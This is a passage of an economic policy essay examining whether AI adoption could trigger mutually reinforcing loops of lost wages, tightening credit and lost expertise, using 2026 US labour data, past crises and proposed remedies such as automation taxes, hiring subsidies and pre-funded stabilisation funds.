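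Resources can also regrow on their own. A growing economy brings in more tax, and officials get better at restructuring loans. If the full strength of each team rises every period by more than 4 per cent of its starting value, the government can eventually clear both backlogs in turn. At 5 per cent, this takes about 19 periods, and the total rises to about 7 before it falls. Money may recover this fast in a good year, but expertise probably can't.

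One loop may also be much stronger than the rest. Suppose the demand loop has a gain of 1.05, the credit loop has a gain of 0.3, and each adds 0.1 to the other. Losses then grow by about 6 per cent a period. Removing the credit loop's own gain barely changes that rate, but cutting the demand loop's gain to 0.9 makes losses shrink by about 8 per cent a period. The right policy in this case is to correct the stronger loop first, and the weaker one may need no policy of its own.

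A good policy can even help rebuild the resources it depends on. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing each automated task by an amount equal to the sales that rival firms lose as a result. In their example with seven firms, a tax of 0.30 per task cuts automation from 65 per cent of tasks to 35 per cent. The government could spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then recovered 65 per cent of their old wage instead of 30 per cent, the right tax would fall to 0.15. The tax could therefore reduce the demand externality and fund part of the remedy, but it would address only that externality. A government would still have to design the tax, collect it and defend it against the firms that pay it.

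Both worked examples also assume that a problem keeps growing at the same rate however large it gets. Real problems run into limits, since firms run out of staff to cut and banks can't lose more than they have lent. If the claims backlog in the earlier example stopped growing at 4, the government could clear the loans in about 16 periods and then deal with the claims, which would still be below the 5 that one team can handle. The same order would work with any ceiling below 4.5. The examples exaggerate the danger for problems that level off early.

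They can also understate it. In the backlog example, each unit of backlog reduces a team's strength by the same amount, so the decline is visible from the start. In Rudolph and Repenning's model, however, performance improves as pressure rises and then gets worse. A government watching its own performance would see its best results shortly before the turning point and might decide it could safely postpone the next problem.

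## Whether the loops are running, and running together

In late 2026, US output was growing quickly, unemployment had fallen to 4.0 per cent, and the Federal Reserve was preparing to raise interest rates to bring inflation down, so the economy did not look short of demand. Humayoon's premise that the loops run together could still come true, but current data can show which of its conditions are in place.

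### Six conditions and their readings

The argument holds only if six things are true at once. For each, the table lists an indicator, the latest US reading and a result that should lower confidence in the argument.

| Condition | Indicator | Latest reading | Reading that would count against the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption outpaces re-employment | Share of unemployed people out of work for 27 weeks or more | 27.6% in October 2026, up from 21.1% in January 2025 | The share falls back towards 21% while firms' use of AI keeps rising |
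| Displaced workers recover little of their income | Their pay a year or two later, compared with their old pay | No national figure; total real pay of all workers rose about 1.2% in a year | Most recover well over half |
| Owners' spending and investment don't fill the gap | Real consumer spending and business investment | Consumer spending +4.2%, equipment +21.8% (annual rates, third quarter of 2026) | Total spending holds up even after AI investment stops growing |
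| Policy is slow | Time from job losses to extra support | Chen's estimates: half a year for existing benefits, one to three years for new programmes | New support arrives within about half a year |
| Couplings are strong | Extra defaults and job cuts in places that lose AI-exposed jobs | No national estimate; banks' capital is close to record levels | Other employers and lenders in those places are barely affected |
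| Delays line up | Dates when pay, credit, tax revenue and the number of experts turn down | No national downturn in total real pay or spending | The downturns come years apart, with recovery in between |

The readings on spending and investment are the clearest, and they count against the argument. The long-term unemployment reading is the most worrying. The national statistics offer only rough proxies for income recovery and the couplings between loops.

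### Jobs that employers never create

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). The loss is less alarming than it sounds because retirements and tighter immigration rules have reduced the number of new jobs the country needs. Economists cited in The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* estimate that it needs between zero and 40,000 a month, down from more than 150,000 in 2024. The economy added an average of 70,000 a month in 2026. Layoffs are also rare, and new claims for unemployment benefits recently fell to their lowest level in more than 57 years.

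The low unemployment rate is less reassuring than it looks, though. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labour force, meaning people who have a job or are looking for one, was about 1.04 million smaller than a year earlier. Over the same year, unemployment fell from 4.5 to 4.0 per cent, or by about 0.8 million people. It fell because the labour force shrank, while the number of people in work hardly changed. Part of the fall in the labour force may come from the government's yearly update to its population estimates each January.

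Unemployment figures can also miss what Humayoon calls passive displacement. Bartesian, a Chicago company that makes home cocktail machines, has no plans for layoffs, but its chief executive said AI tools let him limit hiring, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. Limiting hiring doesn't lead anyone at Bartesian to claim unemployment benefits. He also said he now needs fewer senior executives, who have gone from half of his staff to a tenth in five years, and hires more juniors to manage the tools. This differs from the usual account, in which AI reduces entry-level work.

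Stable unemployment figures are therefore weak evidence against the argument. But the missing jobs should still leave some trace in other data, because the people who would have had them may still be looking for work, have given up, or have taken part-time or worse-paid work.

The number of people who have given up looking for work can't be very large. Even if AI had pushed out all 1.04 million people missing from the labour force, counting them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate only to about 4.6 per cent. A wider measure, which also counts everyone outside the labour force who wants a job, fell from about 7.4 per cent in October to 7.0 in November. This is a single month's change in a survey with a wide margin of error, but large-scale hidden joblessness should push the measure up.

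Long-term unemployment fits the argument better. In January 2025, when unemployment was also about 4 per cent, 21.1 per cent of unemployed people had been out of work for at least 27 weeks (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *26.0 percent of the unemployed had been out of work 27 weeks*, 2026). By October 2026 the figure was 27.6 per cent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026). As a share of the labour force, the long-term unemployed rose from roughly 0.8 to 1.1 per cent. So people who lose a job, or can't find a first one, are waiting longer. AI could be the reason, but so could high interest rates or employers' uncertainty about tariffs and the war with Iran.

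Involuntary part-time work also increased in October, by 339,000 to 4.8 million. Nearly all of the increase came from people who said their employer had too little work for them. The number who could find only part-time work was almost unchanged, although it would probably have grown if AI had reduced full-time openings.

The missing jobs would be easier to see in hiring over a year than in any one month. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). If AI led them to leave 2 per cent of those posts empty, payrolls would grow by 108,000 fewer jobs a month, which is less than the roughly 122,000 that the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats as a statistically significant monthly change. After a year, 1.3 million jobs would be missing. Employers who need fewer people should also advertise fewer posts,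 yet job openings rose to 7.7 million in October, or 1.09 for every unemployed person. Economists say some companies are holding off on filling these posts, partly because they're unsure about AI, so openings can overstate demand for workers.

The figures for office work are mixed. Finance has lost 129,000 jobs since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. But professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, gained 269,000 in the year to October. People over 25 with a university degree had an unemployment rate of 2.6 per cent, but that rate covers all ages over 25, so it could easily hide the trouble that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young people in jobs exposed to AI.

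Supporters of the argument should decide in advance what would change their minds. One reasonable rule would be to conclude that passive displacement is too small to drive L1 if, over another three years of rising AI use by firms, long-term unemployment falls, fewer people want work they can't find, and young people's employment in exposed jobs catches up with that in other jobs. Without some rule like this, supporters could always treat low unemployment as a sign of hidden displacement and high unemployment as proof.

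### A smaller share of a larger income

The labour share looks like much stronger evidence for the argument. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of US businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A wider measure, pay and benefits as a share of all income in the economy, fell to 49.6 per cent. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that if it stays there, 2026 will be the first year since at least 1929 in which workers have received less than half.

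But total pay can rise while its share of output falls. Over the year to the third quarter, real compensation per hour rose by 1.0 per cent and hours worked by 0.2 per cent, so businesses paid about 1.2 per cent more in total after inflation, while output rose by 2.3 per cent. In L1, lower wages reduce spending, but wages as a whole haven't fallen. They may stop growing, though. Average hourly earnings, which leave out benefits, rose by 3.0 per cent in the year to November, while consumer prices rose by 3.8 per cent in the year to October.

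The labour share can also fall without any worker losing income to AI. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 51. A booming chip industry then adds 3 to output but only 0.6 to wages. The labour share drops from 51 to 50.1 per cent, although nobody earns less. Something like this has probably happened in the United States, where technology companies employ relatively few people. They now earn about 30 per cent of S&P 500 profits, up from less than 20 per cent before the pandemic.

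Other causes are older than today's AI. The wider measure peaked at about 58 per cent in 1970 and has declined since, as companies moved production abroad, unions lost members and governments cut taxes on capital. Some of the decline reflects classification, because the official data count the earnings of many law and hedge fund partners as profits. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis suggests that AI may already contribute in a less visible way, if computer science graduates still find work but at lower salaries than they expected. That would be low income replacement without unemployment, and only data that follow individuals from year to year would show it.

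Whether AI lowers wages in the longer run depends largely on how easily it replaces people, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, a 10 per cent fall in the price of AI relative to labour leads firms to use about 20 per cent more AI per worker. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which better AI raises wages unless this elasticity is well above standard estimates. This gives some reason to expect re-employment at good pay. However, people in the model divide their time between work and raising children, so nobody is unemployed, and estimates based on earlier machines may be too low for systems that learn to do more tasks every year.

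### Spending that hides the gap

Real consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent in the third quarter and business spending on equipment at 21.8 per cent, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Prices excluding food and energy rose by 3.3 per cent in the year to October, which also suggests that demand held up. If AI had raised what the economy could produce while weak wages held back spending, firms would have had unsold goods and a reason to cut prices. Tariffs and the war explain some of the rise, but one economist quoted in the article, Christopher Rupkey, increasingly blames strong demand.

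AI investment is one reason for the strength. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent, according to the first estimate for the quarter. Some of that money replaced other spending or left the country. Home building shrank as data centres crowded it out, and imports of computer chips surged. A country that imports most of its AI would get much less of this boost.

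A rough calculation shows how much lost consumption AI investment could offset. If owners spend 35 cents of each extra dollar, as in the earlier example, moving 1 per cent of GDP from wages to profits cuts consumption by 0.5 per cent of GDP. Citadel Securities put AI investment at about 2 per cent of GDP early in the year. That would offset a shift of 4 per cent of GDP if all of it were additional and spent domestically, or 2 per cent if half went on imports. The investment therefore doesn't show that an economy can manage without the lost wages, and whether it can may not be clear until construction slows.

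Consumer spending has a similar weakness, because most of the growth came from higher-income households that rising share prices had made wealthier. By late November AI shares were falling. Real consumer spending was little changed in October, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), though one flat month after a strong quarter isn't unusual.

The boom also makes it hard to measure the demand loop's strength. Suppose AI cost 50,000 jobs at the end of 2022, the loop had a gain of 1.1, and each trip around the loop took a quarter. By the third quarter of 2026, the total loss would be about 1.8 million jobs, or 1.1 per cent of employment. If the gain were 0.34, the earlier rough estimate, the total would be only about 76,000. That loss would be too small to see in the national figures, and the investment boom could hide even the larger one. Researchers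 would do better to compare towns that have many AI-exposed office jobs but no data centres with similar towns that have neither. If shops and restaurants in the exposed towns lost few jobs, a gain above 1 would become very hard to defend.

Policymakers have some room to respond if construction does slow. The Federal Reserve was expected to raise its main rate to about 4.1 per cent in December 2026, which would leave it roughly four percentage points to cut in a slump. Voters can also react faster than people who make the argument assume. Anger about the cost of living helped the Democrats win back Congress in November, and Jason Draho, an investment strategist at UBS, expects politicians to push back if the labour share keeps falling sharply. But a central bank can't cut rates freely while inflation is high, and a new majority in Congress still has to agree on what to do.

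### How quickly firms are adopting AI

AI adoption is growing steadily, at least by the broadest measure, the share of US firms that tell the Census Bureau they use it. That share rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok in *AI and Employment* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years. But a firm that drafts the occasional email with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its claims department, so the share is a poor measure of displacement.

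Large companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above 1 billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This is some evidence against the first premise, that firms automate because it pays. They may be investing ahead of the savings, as firms often do with new technology, but if profits still don't respond in a few years, many will probably cut their AI budgets.

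In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed case for slow change. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A laboratory breakthrough can become a product in months, but a hospital or bank may need many years to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Their main historical comparison is electricity. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when owners redesigned buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology even though it eventually changed almost every industry.

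If they are right, the argument is much weaker in the near term, because slower displacement gives workers more time to find other jobs and governments more time to change their taxes. Productivity figures so far fit their view. Output per hour in US businesses has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but no faster than the average since 1947.

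Citadel Securities reported that early in 2026 the share of working-age adults who used AI for work every day was fairly stable, and that job postings for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year before. Daily use is a better sign of displacement than occasional use, but it can miss automation by employers, since a company can have an agent process invoices overnight without more of its staff using AI every day.

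The firm's argument that computing costs act as a limit is less convincing over the long term. If a task costs 15 euros when a person does it and 3 euros when AI does it, scarce chips would have to make AI five times as expensive before the employer went back to using people. Meanwhile, AI developers are learning to do more with the same chips. Yango cites an estimate by Korinek and McKelvey that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 per cent. At exactly those rates, spending multiplies by 2.4 and output by 21 in a year, so each unit of output costs about 89 per cent less and the 3-euro task would cost about 34 cents.

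That calculation probably overstates the fall in costs for real jobs. A quality adjustment can count better answers that don't help an employer replace anyone, and difficult tasks need more computing than easy ones. Limited computing supply could still delay automation by a year or two, particularly where data centres have to wait for power. It would be a permanent barrier only if costs stopped falling.

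AI's capabilities grew fast in 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* and later updates put this at about three and a half hours for a leading model from August 2025 and about 12 hours for one from February 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that their argument is about adoption, and that higher test scores don't show that organisations such as hospitals have changed how they work.

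Revenue is harder for them to dismiss, because it shows what customers pay for, and few technologies have sold so much so soon. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August, about twice the previous year's level.

These sums are still small next to the national wage bill. Together the two companies were earning about 105 billion dollars a year worldwide, while American workers received roughly 16.4 trillion in pay and benefits. If every dollar of that revenue replaced American labour at 30 per cent of its cost, the ratio in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, AI would replace 350 billion dollars of pay, or about 2.1 per cent of the total. The true figure must be well below that, since many customers live elsewhere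 or use AI to do more work with the same staff. But if revenue doubled twice more, the same calculation would give about 8.5 per cent. The case for slow diffusion describes the economy of late 2026 well, but it will still do so in 2029 only if AI spending grows much more slowly.

### When each loop would act

Even if adoption is fast and every loop is strong, the loops may not peak together. A layoff reduces household spending within a few months. Borrowers often have savings, so defaults and tighter lending might follow one to three years later. In the earlier example, a cut in junior hiring reduces the number of experts only after five years. A child whose school prepares her for work that AI has taken over may not look for a job for fifteen years.

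How these delays combine depends on how long adoption lasts. The table compares a three-year and a twelve-year wave of automation that displace the same total number of workers. The delays are rough assumptions.

| Effect | Delay after each year's adoption | Three-year wave | Twelve-year wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | Up to 1 year | Years 0–4 | Years 0–13 |
| Defaults and tighter credit | 1–3 years | Years 1–6 | Years 1–15 |
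| Fewer experts | 5–15 years | Years 5–18 | Years 5–27 |
| Graduates with the wrong training | 15–25 years | Years 15–28 | Years 15–37 |

In the three-year wave, lost pay and tight credit overlap for three years, but the shortage of experts begins only after household incomes have stopped falling. In the twelve-year wave, all three effects overlap for eight years, but each year's displacement is only a quarter as large, and a bank that would fail after three years of heavy losses may survive twelve years of smaller ones. So a shared cause doesn't guarantee that the loops will run together. Fast adoption strengthens the early loops, while long adoption gives the slow ones time to start. The dangerous case is adoption that is both fast and long, with AI moving into new occupations for a decade or more at a pace that would be hard to absorb for even three years.

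Loops can also affect each other without overlapping in time, if the first depletes a resource that the other needs. Banks may rebuild their capital from a few years' profits, but public debt can take decades to come down, so a bank rescue in year 3 could still limit what a government can spend on training in year 10.

A sudden event could set off several of the faster loops at once. If AI shares crashed, then within about a year wealthy households would spend less, lenders to data centres would lose money, and taxes on profits and capital gains would bring in less. That would be co-activation, but caused by a common shock. The crash wouldn't immediately make experts scarce, although firms short of cash might stop training new ones.

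### Synchronous failure and its critics

*Synchronous Failure* (2015), by Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues, is the best-known account of crises that arrive together. It describes three stages. First, several stresses build up inside one system, such as a banking system, while its balancing loops keep it looking stable. Then the stresses overwhelm those loops and the system changes abruptly. Finally, if other systems change at about the same time, the disruptions can combine into a much larger crisis, which spreads quickly because modern systems are closely connected and often work in similar ways.

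Their case studies are the financial, energy and food crises of 2008–09, which overlapped in several ways. Expensive oil, for example, left indebted households with less money for their mortgages, raised the cost of fertiliser and transport for farmers, and made it more attractive to turn crops into fuel.

AI adoption fits parts of this account. Many employers rely on a few similar AI models, and a long boom could keep conditions looking stable while junior hiring declines. The fit is weaker on the speed of the links between systems, which matters most here. In 2008, oil, food and credit were linked through prices that changed daily, whereas automation takes years to affect expertise or public trust. Slower links give balancing loops more time to act before the next system is in trouble.

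Later researchers, including Homer-Dixon, developed these ideas under the name "polycrisis". In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence and colleagues define it as crises in several global systems that become causally entangled and together do more harm than they would separately. They distinguish common stresses, domino effects and feedbacks between systems. This definition is more precise than everyday use, in which the word often just means a large number of problems.

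The historian Niall Ferguson dismissed the term "polycrisis" in 2023 as a name for history happening. The economics writer Noah Smith objected in *Against "Polycrisis"* (2022) that it overlooks how economies absorb shocks, and that some problems offset others. If AI reduces the need for workers just as immigration falls and many people retire, the two problems could partly cancel out. The American figures for 2026 might reflect this.

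The theory is also hard to test. Almost any two crises share some cause or influence each other slightly, so a researcher who looks for connections will find them. If researchers also treat later calm as a sign that stresses are still building, no outcome could count against the theory. Lawrence and colleagues' definition avoids this problem if people apply it strictly, because it requires the combined harm to be greater than the sum of the separate harms.

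Researchers could apply that comparison to AI in local economies. Suppose incomes fall by 3 per cent in places that lose many AI-exposed jobs but have sound banks, and by 2 per cent in places that have weak banks but lose few of those jobs. If incomes fall by about 5 per cent in places with both problems, the two harms simply add up. If they fall by 8 per cent, the extra 3 points are evidence of coupling, provided the places are otherwise similar. A result close to 5 per cent in many places would be a good reason to abandon the claim that demand and credit strongly reinforce each other, even if job losses were severe.

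## How several loops can be corrected at once

Governments have faced linked feedback loops before. In three crises since 2007, lost income, tight credit and strained public budgets made one another worse, and each time governments and central banks ended up using several policy tools.

### The United States, 2007–09

When US house prices fell, lenders lost money on mortgages, so they cut credit and sold assets, which pushed prices down further. People also lost their jobs because credit was tight, and more of them then missed mortgage payments.

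At first the authorities rescued one firm at a time. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve lent about $29 billion against Bear Stearns's assets so that JPMorgan Chase would buy the bank. Within ten days in September, the government took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and the Fed lent the insurer AIG $85 billion. After each rescue, lenders still had to guess which firm would fail next and whether anyone would save it.

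From October 2008, the measures covered whole markets. Congress approved $700 billion for the financial system, regulators guaranteed new bank debt, and the Fed began buying mortgage securities. A $787 billion stimulus followed in February 2009. In May, regulators published stress tests which estimated that 19 large banks needed about $75 billion more capital in total, so investors no longer had to guess the size of the shortfall. The recession ended in June.

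Political support was scarcer than money. The Treasury put about $245 billion into banks and got back about $275 billion. But the House of Representatives rejected the $700 billion plan on 29 September, and passed it four days later only after share prices had fallen almost 9 per cent in one day. Households got weaker help than banks did. A programme meant to lower mortgage payments for 3 to 4 million homeowners reached fewer than 2 million, and unemployment took until late 2015 to return to 5 per cent.

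### The euro area, 2010–12

The most dangerous loop in the euro area ran between banks and governments. Banks held their own governments' bonds, so they lost money when investors doubted those governments. Investors expected the governments to rescue the banks, so the banks' losses gave them more reason for doubt. In 2008 Ireland guaranteed about 440 billion euros of bank liabilities, more than twice its yearly output. The rescue cost about 64 billion, and by November 2010 the Irish government needed a rescue programme of 85 billion.

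Some remedies strengthened the coupling between banks and governments. In December 2011 and February 2012, the European Central Bank lent banks about 1 trillion euros for three years. This relieved their shortage of cash, but Spanish and Italian banks used part of it to buy more of their governments' bonds. In June 2012, other euro countries offered to lend Spain up to 100 billion euros for its banks. The loan would add to Spain's public debt, and the government's ten-year borrowing cost rose above 7 per cent.

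Two decisions that summer weakened the coupling itself. Leaders agreed to supervise banks jointly, as a step towards sharing the cost of rescues. The ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the ECB offered to buy unlimited amounts of the bonds of governments that accepted certain conditions. It never had to buy any under that programme. By the end of the year Spain's borrowing cost was just over 5 per cent. Unemployment in the euro area still rose to about 12 per cent in 2013, because nothing comparable supported household incomes while governments cut spending.

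### The pandemic, 2020

In March 2020 businesses closed, their workers lost pay, and investors sold even US government bonds to raise cash. This time policymakers introduced the main measures within two weeks. The Fed cut its interest rate to nearly zero on 15 March, and on 23 March it promised to buy as many government bonds and mortgage securities as necessary. On 27 March Congress passed a package of about $2.2 trillion, which included an extra $600 a week for unemployed people, forgivable loans for small firms and a right to postpone payments on many mortgages. In Europe the ECB announced 750 billion euros of purchases, and by April about 6 million Germans were on short-time work, in which people keep their jobs and the state replaces part of their lost pay.

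US unemployment reached 14.8 per cent in April but fell to 6.7 per cent by December. Household disposable income rose in the second quarter even though output shrank by about 8 per cent, so there was no wave of mortgage defaults.

Acting quickly also caused problems. Many states' computer systems were too old to pay each person a set share of lost wages, so Congress chose a flat $600, and most recipients got more than they had earned at work. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud in the unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion. Congress added another $1.9 trillion in support in March 2021, and inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022. Economists disagree about how much of that inflation came from the support and how much from supply shortages and the war in Ukraine.

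### What carries over to AI

The loops that stopped fastest were those with a strong policy instrument aimed directly at them. After 2008, when households had the weakest help, credit recovered well before jobs. In 2020, incomes and credit both held up. This favours correcting loops in parallel, but three cases without a comparison group can't prove it. The euro-area case also fits the earlier finding that a single correction can work if it is large enough and weakens the right link.

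All three crises were sudden and visible. In 2008 one bad day on the stock market changed enough votes in the House to pass the rescue. Erosion through AI adoption would be gradual, with no single day that pushed legislators to act. Long-term unemployment might rise by a few tenths of a point a year while economists argued about whether interest rates or remote work were the cause.

The pandemic was also expected to end, so support could sustain a closed restaurant until its customers came back. A claims department that has switched to software may never rehire. Central banks could also create unlimited money, at least in their own currency, but they can't create experienced auditors or teachers that way.

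Past rescues can also make later ones harder. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* describes a draft House resolution from October 2026 that cites the 2008 bailouts. The resolution would commit Congress to refusing extra money or special regulatory help to firms facing collapse because of AI investments, and to supporting harmed Americans instead. That might preserve public money and political support for household aid. But if banks lost so much that they stopped lending to sound businesses, Congress would have given up a tool for correcting the credit loop. Congress could instead make the banks' owners bear the losses while adding enough capital to keep the banks lending.

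### Six instruments against the layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six policies by their effect on one link, the sales that a firm's automation costs its rivals. Putting illustrative policies into their formulas, for the earlier example with seven firms, gives these shares of automated tasks:

| Policy | What firms choose | Highest joint profit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 65% | 35% | 30 |
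| Retraining that raises income replacement from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% | 15 |
| Universal basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Five of the seven firms agree to hold back | 45% for the five, 65% for the others | 35% | 10 and 30 |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

People receive basic income whether or not they have a job, so replacing a worker with software costs the firm and its rivals as much in lost sales as before. A payment that goes only to displaced workers would reduce those lost sales, because it replaces part of the workers' lost income. If higher demand attracts new competitors, basic income could slightly widen the gap, since each firm would bear a smaller share of the loss.

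A profit tax fails for a similar reason. It takes the same percentage of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Profit-sharing helps a little because workers spend some of the money in the sector. An agreement among firms helps more, but each member gains by breaking it.

Retraining halves the gap and slightly raises automation. The rise occurs because displaced workers keep more of their spending power, so automation does less damage. For anyone worried about incomes, this may be a better result than the table suggests.

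The tax closes the gap by charging a firm for its rivals' lost sales, but the paper's claim that only a tax can do this is too strong. In the same model, a law that made firms pay displaced workers severance worth about a third of their wage would also bring automation down to roughly 35 per cent. Both measures work because the firm pays for each task it automates. The paper treats severance as something workers bargain for and finds that it leaves a gap, partly because the payment also lowers the automation rate that would maximise joint profit. Unlike severance, a tax could also cover jobs that firms never create.

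Whether firms would accept the tax depends on who gets the revenue. Without a tax, they end up 0.016 per position ahead of where they would be with no automation. If the government divides the revenue equally among firms, they end up 0.061 ahead. If it divides the revenue equally among workers, firms end up 0.009 ahead, and workers' income rises from 0.545 to 0.86. Firms would then be only slightly worse off than without the tax, but they would probably still lobby against it.

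### Taxing the right thing

A tax authority would have to decide what counts as automation. If a law firm uses software to draft contracts and hires no new juniors, it may have automated the work juniors would have done, or it may just have fewer clients. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records, which the authority can demand and rival firms can't. They add that even a rough tax would help. In the example, a tax of 0.15, half the right amount, would recover three-quarters of the lost profit.

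Too high a tax would block useful automation. If displaced workers recovered 65 per cent of their old wage and the government still charged 0.30, firms would automate 37.5 per cent of tasks, although 52.5 per cent would be best for them jointly. Even the correct rate is set to maximize firms' joint profit, which isn't necessarily best for customers. A country acting alone could also push the work abroad. Possible remedies include international coordination or a charge at the border, as some governments impose for carbon.

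No large economy has tried a tax like this. South Korea came closest in the late 2010s, when it reduced a tax break for investment in automation.

### A temporary bridge

The reverse big push calls for a different policy because firms in that model follow one another. In the central example, AI can replace 37.5 per cent of a team. Once all firms have automated, a firm that rebuilds its team loses about 1.8 per cent of a full payroll by doing so. A government could restart hiring by paying each firm that keeps a full team slightly more than that loss, plus an amount for recruitment costs. The payment could shrink as more firms rebuilt. Once the share of firms with full teams passed the tipping point of 52 per cent, firms would keep full teams without the payment.

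Ending the support at 52 per cent is risky, because firms that expect others to automate afterwards may do so themselves. Banerjee and Wang therefore recommend keeping the support until that expectation could no longer come true. If firms reorganise about once a year, discount future profits at 5 per cent, and spend a tenth of a year's payroll to replace a team, the safe level is about 73 per cent. If every firm that reorganises rebuilds its team, the economy reaches that level from zero in about 16 months, compared with 9 months for 52 per cent. If replacing a team cost nothing, no level would be safe in this example.

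A government could provide this support by subsidising firms that keep their teams, buying services that people have checked, or temporarily taxing AI that works unattended. The tax would cost the government nothing. Support for full teams could also protect expertise, if the people in them do real work and train juniors.

Basic income would have some effect in this model because it would raise local spending, which makes staff more valuable. But if the model starts from full automation, basic income would have to raise spending by about 12 per cent of a full payroll to match the effect of a direct payment of 1.8 per cent.

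The main danger is that temporary support becomes permanent. If AI improved until it could replace 42 per cent of a team, firms would automate again as soon as support ended. Banerjee and Wang would then favour permanent support if full teams were still better for the local economy, and no support if they weren't. A government could hardly measure the difference between 37.5 and 42 per cent, and AI might improve from one to the other within months. By then, the firms receiving support would have a reason to insist that they deserved it permanently.

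### Paying in advance

Humayoon's case for acting early rests on six stages, which he sets out in *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*:

| Stage | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 1 Efficiency | Productivity gains are high, and corrective resources are intact |
| 2 Stress build-up | Displacement speeds up, borrowing hides lost income, and graduates struggle to find work |
| 3 Propagation | Credit tightens and public services get worse |
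| 4 Compounding | Weak demand shows in the data, and politics fragments |
| 5 Correction under severe pressure | Only large measures with money already set aside can still change the outcome |
| 6 Stabilisation | Low growth and high inequality persist |

He thinks governments should act in stage 2, when the problems are visible but public money, credit and state capacity still work. They would first persuade the public that falling incomes are the problem, while building up a fund from AI's gains and moving taxes from labour and consumption to capital and wealth. Wage support would come next, followed by education reform, cleaner energy for AI and international rules. Each step has to begin before the previous one is finished. This overlap makes particular sense for education reform, which he expects to take 8 to 15 years, or 5 to 7 in an emergency.

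The stages have no thresholds, so governments can't use them to decide when to act. In late 2026 the United States only partly fitted stage 2. Young people were losing ground in some exposed jobs, but household debt was too low to suggest that borrowing was hiding a large loss of income. Humayoon's first step is the hardest because it calls for public agreement while economists still disagree about whether AI is to blame.

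He calls early funding a "structural precondition" because of the redistribution paradox. This overstates the need for it, since taxes on capital soften the loss of revenue, and governments borrowed what they needed in 2020. Paying down public debt in good years would create similar room to borrow. Early funding matters more for a country that has high debt or whose lenders might lose confidence just as displacement began.

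Suppose a government pays 0.5 per cent of GDP into a fund every year for ten years, and the fund's return is 3 percentage points higher than the economy's growth rate. The fund will then hold about 5.7 per cent of GDP. If displacement then costs workers 3 per cent of GDP a year, the fund can replace half of that for about four years. If the losses never come, the government still has the money, though it will have had ten years of higher taxes or lower spending. US demand was strong and inflation was high in late 2026, so saving more would also have reduced the pressure on interest rates, which made it a fairly good time to start.

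Senator Sanders has proposed a version of such a fund. According to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), companies with at least $200 million in AI revenue would pay a special tax in shares until the state owned half of the large AI developers. The shares would probably gain value if AI profitably replaced many workers, which is when people would need the money. But the fund would be poor insurance against a crash, because the shares would lose value if returns on AI investment were disappointing.

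The income might also be modest. A half stake in companies worth a combined $2 trillion would yield $40 billion a year at a 4 per cent return, equal to about 0.24 per cent of American workers' pay and benefits. Owning half of the industry would give the government a financial interest in faster automation, even though the plan aims to give the public more control over it.

### Triggers that need no vote

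Automatic triggers save time by settling the political argument in advance. When an indicator passes a set level, benefits rise or last longer without a new law. They return to normal when the indicator falls again, which reduces the risk that support continues long after the crisis.

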